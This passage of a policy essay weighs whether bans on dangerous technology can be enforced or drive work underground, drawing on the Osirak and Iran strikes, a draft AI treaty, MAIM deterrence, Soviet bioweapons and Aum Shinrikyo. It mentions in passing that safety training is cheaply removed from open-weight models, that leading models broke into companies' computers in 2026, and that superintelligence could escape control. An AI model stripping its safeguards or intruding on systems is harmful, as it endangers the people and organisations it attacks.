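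In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel called the raid self-defence, but the Security Council condemned it unanimously. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that Osirak was poorly suited to making bombs and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a much larger secret programme. Inspectors largely missed that programme until 1991. Supporters of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Israel's 2007 bombing of a secret Syrian reactor supports their case better, because Syria is not known to have built another.

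On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Nine days later the United States joined, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. American estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterward the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify where that uranium was.

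The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In mid-June the American and Iranian governments signed a 14-point memorandum, which *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) described as a broad agreement in principle to end the war. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected inspections to resume under it. But Iran had kept his inspectors out of its enrichment sites since the 2025 conflict (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*), and Grossi had called communication with Tehran "broken" (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites*). *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* (The Jerusalem Post) estimated that even with Iran's cooperation, crews would probably need weeks or months, heavy machinery and protective suits to recover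 the uranium.

These cases support both sides of the dispute over air strikes. The attacks on Iraq and Iran probably delayed each country's ability to build a bomb, but they also left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Repeated strikes could extend the delay only if the attacker kept finding the targets. Suppose each strike gains two years and the attacker has a 90% chance each time of finding the rebuilt sites. A ten-year delay takes five strikes, and the chance that all five succeed is about 59%. Delay is most useful when something else is likely to end the programme in the meantime, such as a negotiated agreement or a new government.

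### Enforcement in the draft AI treaty

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would reward membership by letting only members buy AI chips and the machines that make them, much as the Montreal Protocol's members stopped trading CFCs with non-members. A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the treaty's council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the violator surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

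Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any member could take them against any country, member or not, given credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the attacker would first have to try milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to announce its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it could not seek territory or a change of government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack, but members would not need its permission beforehand, so neither China nor the United States could use a veto to protect itself.

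The draft would also stop states from escaping the ban by withdrawing, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence.

The legal basis for these attacks is weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as applying "if an armed attack occurs", and Israel failed to persuade the Security Council with a similar argument in 1981. Members could agree among themselves to accept such attacks, but their agreement would not bind countries that never signed.

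Other countries might also have little time to respond, because the draft lets countries keep their existing chips under supervision. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They accepted the shorter warning time so that people could keep using today's AI.

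Barnett worried that leaders might not commit to using force, which would leave the threat too weak. He added that leaders frightened enough to halt their own AI development would probably be frightened enough to enforce the halt abroad. That seems right when the violator is weak, but a leader who greatly fears superintelligence might still be unwilling to bomb a nuclear power.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

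In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence that could begin without a treaty. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, so neither would make a bid for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

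The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead wreck the dangerous project before it was finished. The state might begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that large data centres are easy targets because they give off too much heat to be easily put underground.

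Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. If it values success at 1,000 points and sees a 10% chance that the sabotage will fail, trying is worth up to 100 points. Sabotage may fail more often than that. MIRI's essay pointed out that developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to an undamaged one. In the war games its author had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never halted them.

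Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all talks and kept going, others would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. But those measures amount to deterrence by punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war, according to MIRI's essay.

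A state also has to know what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks suggested drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. But AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in small steps without ever plainly crossing it. By the time a crossing was clear, there might be little time left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expected the process to take months or years from that point, and noted that vague threats can still deter. For example, the United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down its power grid.

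Vagueness about the line is more dangerous when neither side can see clearly what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which China buys chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, and American officials might mistake the purchases for a race to superintelligence. The officials could also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised them in January 2025. If each government fears that the other may misread the evidence and attack, both have a reason to attack first.

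Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum feared that better computer security would make this worse. If states could no longer hack each other's projects, they could threaten them only with missiles. In a review of the debate, Oscar Delaney drew the odd conclusion that someone who wants MAIM to work should oppose giving AI companies the strongest protection against hackers. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and smaller states to steal dangerous models.

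In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimated the odds that the whole scheme would work. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they succeeded, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The combined chance is about 25%. These figures are guesses, but a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

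Some RAND researchers want to make losing the AI race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposed mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasised resilience, but partly to keep American AI development going. A country that can withstand a rival's lead has less reason to attack, but an AI industry built to survive attack would also be harder to stop if it broke a ban.

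### Who could punish the United States or China?

No outside body could force the United States or China to obey a ban, because both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines and Taiwan could withhold chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. Each can also hurt the other's trade. After China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports in October 2025, the two governments reached a trade truce within weeks. Such pressure can win concessions over tariffs, but it might do little to deter a government that sees a chance of lasting dominance.

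Other countries can stop complying too. In 2019 the United States left the 1987 missile treaty after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. But ending an agreement punishes a cheat only if the other side can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead of that size has not let the United States dominate China. But if AI systems could greatly speed up their own development, a six-month lead might be decisive, and the other side would then have no effective threat left.

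Fear of the technology itself could deter a state more than fear of a rival. A leader who thinks the chance of losing control of superintelligence is high enough expects to gain nothing by building it alone, so no penalty is needed. If a leader is close to that point, a small rise in their estimate of the risk could deter them more than most sanctions.

Both governments would have to share such fear, and it would have to last. It would fade if researchers seemed to be learning how to control the technology, even if they were wrong. A ban between the two powers would therefore depend mainly on what their leaders believed. Inspections would serve to reassure them, and the threat of resuming development would serve to discourage small violations. Force would be useful mostly against weaker countries, which might well resent a ban that the strongest members could leave without being punished.

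### Watching everyone

Punishing governments does not help if individuals can cause the disaster themselves. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesised that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the policing of individuals and cooperation between states improve greatly.

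If one person a year tried to use such a weapon, the police would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts to keep the chance of even one success in a century below 10%. Deterrence would not achieve that rate, because some of the people involved would be willing to die.

Bostrom therefore imagined a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, ironically named a "freedom tag". Computers would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He suggested the world might need such a system if it drew a black ball, and he acknowledged that it could strengthen oppressive governments.

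Critics of such surveillance say its dangers are at least as real as the weapon's. A government that could see every attempt to build a bomb could also see every attempt to organise against the government. If it were a world government, no free country would be left to shelter its opponents or set a better example. A system that watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each year would produce eight million false suspects annually. The officials running the system would also be the people best placed to develop the forbidden technology in secret.

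Scher and colleagues faced a milder version of this objection, since their treaty would track chips and AI researchers. They replied that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because between one and ten people might end up controlling it. They also proposed international oversight and narrow legal powers. Their comparison is persuasive only if somebody is likely to build superintelligence soon and keep control of it, whereas the treaty would reduce privacy as soon as it took effect.

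For now, a ban on superintelligence would require far less surveillance than Bostrom imagined, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. But if algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubted that anyone could monitor those computers, and thought it would be wrong to try. They wanted to restrict research partly because watching a few thousand scientists now might spare later governments from having to choose between watching everyone and giving up the ban.

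## Do bans drive research underground and into worse hands?

Some people would evade any ban, however good the inspectors and however credible the threats. Critics of relinquishment argue that these would be the worst people to have the technology, so a ban that mostly worked could be more dangerous than no ban.

In a June 2000 interview with the magazine *Ubiquity*, Merkle said that relinquishing a technology, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all" (Foresight Institute, *Merkle to ACM*). He argued that the most responsible developers would drop out, and that if the ban were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% would develop the technology. A few months later, in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) also expected a ban on a whole field to push work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and to give terrorists and other "less responsible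 practitioners" a monopoly on deadly expertise.

The argument contains four claims, any of which can be true without the others: that banned work continues somewhere, that the people who continue it are less responsible than those who stop, that secrecy removes outside review and good safety practice, and that defenders lose the open research they need.

A ban that removes responsible researchers from a field does not add irresponsible ones. A terrorist who would ignore the ban would also do the research if it were legal, and could then read everyone else's results and buy equipment openly. A ban increases the danger only if it makes the remaining projects more dangerous, weakens the defences against them, or stops a careful developer who would have finished first and protected everyone else.

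Whether researchers go underground depends partly on whether they believe the technology is dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that regulation might fail if developers privately thought the fears were overblown and obeyed only the letter of the law. The biologists who gave up mirror life did so without enforcement because they feared it themselves.

The claim about defences also depends on what a ban covers. An essay excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* described broad relinquishment as only a distraction from the race to build defensive technologies. Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence, estimating that defensive software had kept their damage well below a tenth of 1% of the benefit people got from computers and networks. But many countries had already made it a crime to release a virus, and researchers went on studying how to stop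 them. The Biological Weapons Convention likewise permits work on vaccines. A ban on superintelligence would hinder defensive research more, because researchers who want to learn how to control very capable systems would have only weaker ones to study.

### How dangerous would the survivors have to be?

As an illustration, suppose a hundred open projects each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A ban ends 95 of the projects and drives the other five into hiding, where each one's risk of causing a catastrophe rises to 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, even though each surviving project is ten times as dangerous.

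The ban does harm only if each of the five has more than about an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, 18 times the original figure. The break-even point depends heavily on how many projects survive:

| Projects left after the ban | Break-even chance for each | Increase in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 2 times |
| 20 | 5% | 5 times |
| 5 | 18% | 18 times |
| 1 | 63% | 63 times |

It is therefore much easier to argue against a leaky ban than a tight one, which is roughly the opposite of what Merkle's remark suggests. Taken literally, his 99.99% means that a ban would stop all but one of 10,000 open projects. If each had a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, together they would again carry a 63% risk. For the ban not to reduce that risk, the remaining project would have to become more than 6,000 times as dangerous as before. A group that wanted a catastrophe and was likely to succeed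 might come close, but it would have been just as malicious without the ban.

Merkle's argument is stronger if the first developer to succeed determines what happens afterwards, because a responsible winner could then protect the world from later developers. Suppose a responsible winner has a 10% chance of causing disaster and a reckless one 50%, and that without a ban responsible developers win nine times in ten. The overall risk is then 14%. If a ban leaves only reckless developers and one of them is certain to finish, the risk rises to 50%. But if those developers, working in secret, have less than a 28% chance of ever finishing, the ban still makes the world safer.

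The hundred-project model also assumes that projects fail independently. If they all used the same method with the same undetected flaw, they would all fail together or not at all, and the risk from a hundred projects would be the same 1% as the risk from one. Five secret projects with a shared risk of 10% would then be ten times as dangerous as the hundred open ones. This is a serious objection for AI because the leading companies use similar methods, though they don't all take the same precautions.

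A ban can also increase the total risk by ending the open research that produces defences. If losing that research doubled the danger of each hidden project from 10% to 20%, the combined risk would be 67%, slightly higher than with no ban.

Delay is a reason to favour the ban. Suppose the open projects would take ten years and the hidden ones thirty. If the danger is spread evenly over those periods, the chance of catastrophe in the first ten years is 63% without the ban and 16% with it. People could use the extra time to build defences or learn how to make the technology safe, provided the ban allowed that work.

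### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme ever known. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counted 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. They belonged to three ministries and to Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian only in name.

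The convention did not cause this programme, which dated from 1928. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the great expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. No documents from the decision are public, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructed six reasons for it from interviews and memoirs:

- The old programme gave its supporters an institutional base.
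- A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the military would get it for them.
- The armed forces tended to copy any new Western technology.
- Military planners thought the weapons might be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
- The government had a good chance of keeping the work secret.

Only the chance of secrecy had much to do with the treaty, and it made cheating seem likely to succeed. The Soviet and American negotiators had made cheating easier by removing a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from an earlier British draft. The convention came into force in March 1975 with no inspectors to enforce it, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

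The programme had also been secret long before anyone outlawed it. In 1938 the defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, declared that the country was "fully prepared" to use biological weapons if its enemies did, and the other leaders considered this a gross indiscretion. Once the treaty banned the weapons, the government could no longer admit to having them in order to deter an attack.

Mistrust also survived the treaty. From 1965, American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false information about U.S. weapons research. For more than a year after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, a double agent was still reporting that the work continued in secret. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and concluded that the false information did not affect their decision, but Zilinskas thought that articles in the West and military intelligence reports had helped persuade Soviet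 generals that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Inspectors in both countries could have shown the generals that they were wrong.

The secret Soviet programme gives some support to the claim about lost defences. Zilinskas judged that the NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack, partly because they didn't know what the Soviet Union had. But open information had also helped the Soviet programme. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed earlier American work, and that the US Defense Department had been extremely careless about publishing details of its weapons.

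### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter in a vent. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Soviet reports acknowledged 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* explains that the true figures remain unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

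The military did not tell local health authorities what they were dealing with. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggested that doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. The government blamed contaminated meat for over a decade. Some experts believed this, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. He told a US Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation, but changed his mind after visiting the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the study that followed, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

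Laboratories that work openly also have accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists infections from ordinary research alongside those from weapons programmes. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England died of smallpox, almost certainly from a strain kept in a laboratory in the same building. Smallpox spreads from person to person and anthrax generally doesn't, so this accident could have become far worse than the one at Sverdlovsk. Because the laboratory worked openly, doctors could contain the outbreak. They identified the disease, then traced and vaccinated hundreds of people who might have been exposed. The only other person to fall ill was the photographer's mother, who recovered.

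Sverdlovsk is therefore good evidence that secrecy makes dangerous work more dangerous, but weaker evidence that a ban does. The convention gave Soviet leaders an extra motive to lie, but they also hid accidents that broke no treaty, such as the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank in the Urals.

The aftermath does fit the displacement claim. Boris Yeltsin, the region's former party chief, recalled that the head of the KGB had ordered production there to be scrapped. He later learned that the laboratories had moved elsewhere. A new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, made up for the lost production. But the accident prompted this move, not the treaty, which was seven years old by then.

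### The Khan network

Pakistan's nuclear weapons program shows more clearly how restrictions can drive work underground. In 1975 the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan left a uranium enrichment plant in the Netherlands, probably with blueprints and lists of suppliers, and soon took charge of Pakistan's own enrichment project. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty did not bind it, but exporting countries restricted what it could buy. France agreed to sell it a plant for extracting plutonium, then backed out in 1978 under American pressure. Khan's buyers used embassies, front companies and false customers to get around the controls.

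Khan then turned the purchasing network into a business. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) describes how the network sold second-hand Pakistani centrifuges to Iran and North Korea and agreed to supply Libya with a weapon design and a complete enrichment plant of 10,000 centrifuges. FAS's *A study of the AQ Khan network* quotes the researcher Christopher Clary, who judged this the worst loss of control over nuclear technology in history.

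*A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) reports that a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, blamed the controls themselves for part of this black-market trade. It found that forty years of tighter limits on transfers between governments had brought in private companies as an additional source of nuclear technology. But the study also listed weak export controls among the factors that helped Khan most. One of his suppliers claimed to have dealt with perhaps a thousand European companies, and many industrialists reasoned that if they refused to sell, somebody else would. Governments also let the trade grow when they had other priorities. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 but offered to restore it nine months later, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan.

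Buying on the black market was expensive and unreliable. Some of Khan's goods were so poor that he had to send replacements. The CIA thought Libya had paid him $100 million, but Libyan officials said they understood the price to be $200 million. Libya's order required roughly a million parts, many from a factory in Malaysia, and such a large operation was hard to hide. Western intelligence services had informers inside the network by 2003, when they intercepted a shipment in the Italian port of Taranto.

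Two of the three customers still got much or all of what they wanted. Iran developed several generations of centrifuge from Khan's drawings and samples, and North Korea built a working enrichment plant, although analysts still argue about how much either owed to him. Few countries would have sold openly to either government, so the controls did leave the trade to some of the least trusted buyers. Without any controls, those buyers and dozens of other states could have ordered from the original manufacturers.

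### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other private group to the terrorists with deadly expertise that Kurzweil feared. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and it spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons. *A graphic warning from Japan* (Times Higher Education, 2005) notes that the cult recruited at universities and that the five main perpetrators of its best-known attack had science degrees from leading institutions.

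The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made chemical weapons in secret because it was planning mass murder, not because a ban had driven the work underground. Japan had no law against making such weapons at the time, as IPPNW (2023) pointed out. On 20 March 1995 members of the cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring more than 5,000. Parliament passed a ban 16 days later, according to METI's *Chemical Weapons*.

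Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. The cult made repeated attacks in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1995, but as far as anyone knows they harmed no one. Bleek put this down partly to bungling and partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a job and can't easily get from books. The head of the programme had studied viruses but had little experience with bacteria. Secrecy also made the work harder, because the cult avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that investigators would trace its purchases. When police arrested three of its leaders for land fraud in 1990, the others expected a raid, dismantled their weapons facilities and did not start again in earnest until 1992.

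The cult's chemical programme shows how much harm an incompetent group can do if nobody stops it. A sarin attack on Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, and the police did not connect it with the cult, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. A year earlier, neighbours had complained of a foul smell and a strange residue around one of the cult's buildings. Police collected samples but did not test them until after the Tokyo attack. A law against making such weapons would have given them a reason to investigate further.

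*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that the attack led senior American politicians and political scientists to predict that terrorists would use such weapons to cause mass casualties within five or ten years. No terrorist has since killed thousands of people in this way. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a team that interviewed imprisoned members of the cult, warned against taking too much comfort from its failures. His team, quoted by CNAS (2011), compared the risk to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

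The deadliest biological attack in the United States in recent decades seems to have come from an authorised laboratory. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute, but he killed himself before any trial and some experts still doubt the finding. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job in legal defensive research gave him the training and material that Aum Shinrikyo never managed to obtain.

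### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. This was germline editing, which makes changes that the children can pass on to their descendants. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited it but set no criminal penalty.

The guidelines were part of the reason He worked in secret. Investigators found that his team had forged an ethics approval and kept the work from the authorities. Yet he had told several American scientists, most of whom kept quiet, and he had hired a publicist. He seems to have expected fame once the babies were born, so he hid the experiment only until it was too late for anyone to stop it.

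The secrecy badly harmed the science. When outside experts saw the data, they pointed out that He Jiankui had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and that the editing might have missed some of the embryos' cells. Fathers with HIV also had a cheaper and safer way to have healthy children. Honest reviewers would have raised all of this before the pregnancy, and would almost certainly have stopped the project.

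Research on gene-edited babies does not appear to have moved underground after He Jiankui's experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal law. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov had announced similar plans in 2019, but his country's health ministry called them premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. A third edited child was born in China from He's own experiment, but nobody else announced one over the next several years.

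Interest in embryo editing revived openly, including among investors. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study it, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates because American law blocked clinical trials. Preventive said it would not try to create a baby until research had shown that the method was safe. If the company did move, its research would shift to a more permissive country, where governments could at least see it and negotiate about it.

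### Prohibition

The American ban on alcohol is a clear case of a ban that created an underground industry. From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution prohibited making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Smugglers and gangsters such as Al Capone took over much of the trade from brewers and distillers that had operated legally before the ban.

No official figures exist for illegal drinking, so economists infer it from its effects. In 1991 Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated alcohol consumption from deaths from alcoholism and liver cirrhosis, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals. They found that it fell at first to about 30% of its level before Prohibition, then rose to 60–70% within several years. Prohibition probably did not cause the whole fall, because drinking had already begun to decline during the First World War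 and many states had their own laws.

Alcohol also became more dangerous. Bootleggers sold industrial alcohol that the government had ordered manufacturers to poison, and by some estimates it killed thousands of people. In 1930 an adulterated ginger extract paralysed tens of thousands. If consumption settled at 65% of its old level, the ban reduced total harm only if the average drink became less than about one and a half times as harmful. By that crude test Prohibition may well have failed, at least in its later years, especially counting gang violence and corruption.

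Alcohol was about as hard to ban as any product could be. Millions of people wanted it every week, anyone could make it in a kitchen, and a large part of the public never thought drinking was wrong. Superintelligence has no consumers yet, and building it would currently take enormous data centres. A ban on AI models that people already use at work and at home would be much closer to Prohibition.

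### Would the argument rule out every law?

Every law has some violators, and most laws leave the forbidden activity to the people least willing to obey. If a ban had to be 100% effective to be worth having, governments would have to repeal their laws against murder and abandon the Biological Weapons Convention. Kurzweil did not accept that conclusion, since he himself favoured banning the most dangerous applications.

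Merkle could fairly answer that society survives individual burglaries, while a single self-replicating machine might cause a catastrophe. But if one machine is enough, each legal project is another chance for that catastrophe to happen, and it spreads knowledge and equipment that an illegal project can use. Leaving the field open therefore becomes more dangerous as the harm from a single failure increases.

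Secrecy also makes the work harder. He Jiankui had a small team, Aum Shinrikyo had nobody with the right experience, and Khan's customers got second-hand machines at inflated prices. A hidden AI project could not advertise for staff, publish results to attract talented researchers or raise money from ordinary investors. The Soviet programme is the exception, and it had the backing of a superpower with its own scientists and factories.

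### Open models and artificial experts

These handicaps may not last. Companies release many AI models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Users can remove the safety training from such a model fairly cheaply, and its developer cannot recall it. A ban on training new models would leave these models in circulation, and falling computing requirements and smuggled chips would make it easier for a hidden group to improve them.

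Criminals and government hackers already use AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes services called WormGPT and FraudGPT that sold criminals help with deceptive emails and other attacks. It also cites reports by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google that hackers working for Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using language models to translate documents and sort through stolen email.

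These attacks are evidence that AI reaches people who misuse it, but a ban was not the cause. The attackers used models that companies had published or offered access to. Even the most responsible developers have not always been safe, since the models that broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026 belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

AI could also supply the expertise that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Allison and Herzog argue that language models may soon replace some of the specialists that a nuclear weapons programme needs, including their tacit knowledge. Companies improve their models' general scientific ability for ordinary customers, so nobody has to build a model for weapons work. Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite, doubts that states will find AI easy to absorb, since weak institutions have struggled with earlier technologies. The two reply that most countries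 already have skilled users of commercial AI, and compare them to the drone-racing hobbyists who formed the core of Ukraine's military drone operations.

If AI assistants become expert enough, they will make hidden projects of all kinds more likely to succeed. In the earlier example of a race between responsible and reckless developers, the ban was safer as long as the reckless developers had less than a 28% chance of finishing. Suppose that chance is 10% today and AI assistants raise it to 40%. The ban would then do more harm than good. But a hidden group can only use assistants that already exist or that it can build itself. An early ban would leave it with weaker ones, whereas continued open development would give better ones to everybody, including terrorists. The growing ability of AI is therefore a stronger argument against a late ban than against an early one.

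### Terrorists, rogue states and great powers

Of the different groups that "worse hands" could mean, terrorists have the worst intentions and the fewest resources. They cannot train a leading AI model, so for now the main danger is that they will misuse someone else's. A ban on more advanced models would limit what they could download or steal, but it would not affect the models they already have. Governments need better defences against those, such as the non-digital backups for critical infrastructure that Dubber and Lazar recommended.

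A state such as North Korea has more money, its own scientists and a long record of evading controls. It built nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions, so a ban cannot rely on poverty to stop it. Hardware would probably hold back its AI work, because it cannot make advanced chips and would have to smuggle them in. If the United States and China stopped publishing research and selling chips, North Korea would progress more slowly than it does now, and the two countries would have years to find a secret project and put pressure on it. The two countries would have much less time if dangerous systems came to need only a few hundred chips.

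Great powers could hide the most research. The United States or China could staff a secret project with some of its best scientists, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. The project's leaders might be no more reckless than the heads of today's AI companies, and they might protect dangerous models better from theft. But they would answer to very few outsiders, and after an accident they would have the same motive to lie as the generals at Sverdlovsk.

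But such a project could easily exist without a ban. The Manhattan Project secretly employed more than 100,000 people when no treaty forbade the bomb. Dubber and Lazar expected governments to build autonomous cyber weapons whatever anyone else did, because threatening to shut off a rival's electricity, fuel or water is useful in a dispute. They thought smaller powers would find such weapons especially attractive as a cheaper deterrent than nuclear arms, and that competition would push states to deploy them before fully testing them. For the great powers, the realistic alternative to a hidden project under a ban may be a military project in an arms race, which would probably be just as secret and much larger.

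## Would a narrower or temporary ban be more feasible?

Campaigners usually ask for something smaller than a ban on a whole field of technology, such as a ban on one dangerous application, a pause, or better preparation for a disaster. These measures require governments to give up less, which weakens the sceptic's claim that governments will never want them. They may still fail because states cannot agree, some states cheat, or the work continues in secret.

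### Kurzweil's narrow ban

Kurzweil thought that relinquishment "at the right level" belonged in any ethical response to dangerous technology. In an article excerpted by the Foresight Institute, he gave the example of the institute's own proposed guideline, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Their other work would continue. He also mentioned Merkle's broadcast architecture, a safeguard that would require each machine to get the codes for copying itself from a secure central server. A machine that escaped and lost contact with the server could not multiply.

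This ban would require manufacturers to give up very little. They have no use for a machine that can copy itself in the wild, and in 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need self-copying machines. Careful researchers would also stay in the field and could work on defences, so the ban avoids much of the danger that Kurzweil saw in a broad one. But it adds no new protection against cheating. The permitted research would teach a hostile group much of what it needed, and no inspectors enforce the guideline. The guideline is also untested, because nobody has yet built a self-copying nanomachine.

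The line is less clear than it sounds. A machine that needs a rare industrial chemical could not spread through a forest, but it might spread through a chemical plant or a polluted river. An engineer could then adapt it in small steps to run on more common substances, and no single step would look like a breach. Biologists face a similar problem in deciding where work towards mirror life should stop.

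### Slowing the danger and hastening the defences

In a 2002 argument quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Bostrom wrote that a technology promising large profits is probably impossible to prevent. Because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, he thought a fully effective ban would be extremely difficult, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban might be enough for CFCs, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying nanomachines could be fatal.

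Bostrom concluded that governments should focus on how fast technologies arrive and in what order, slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

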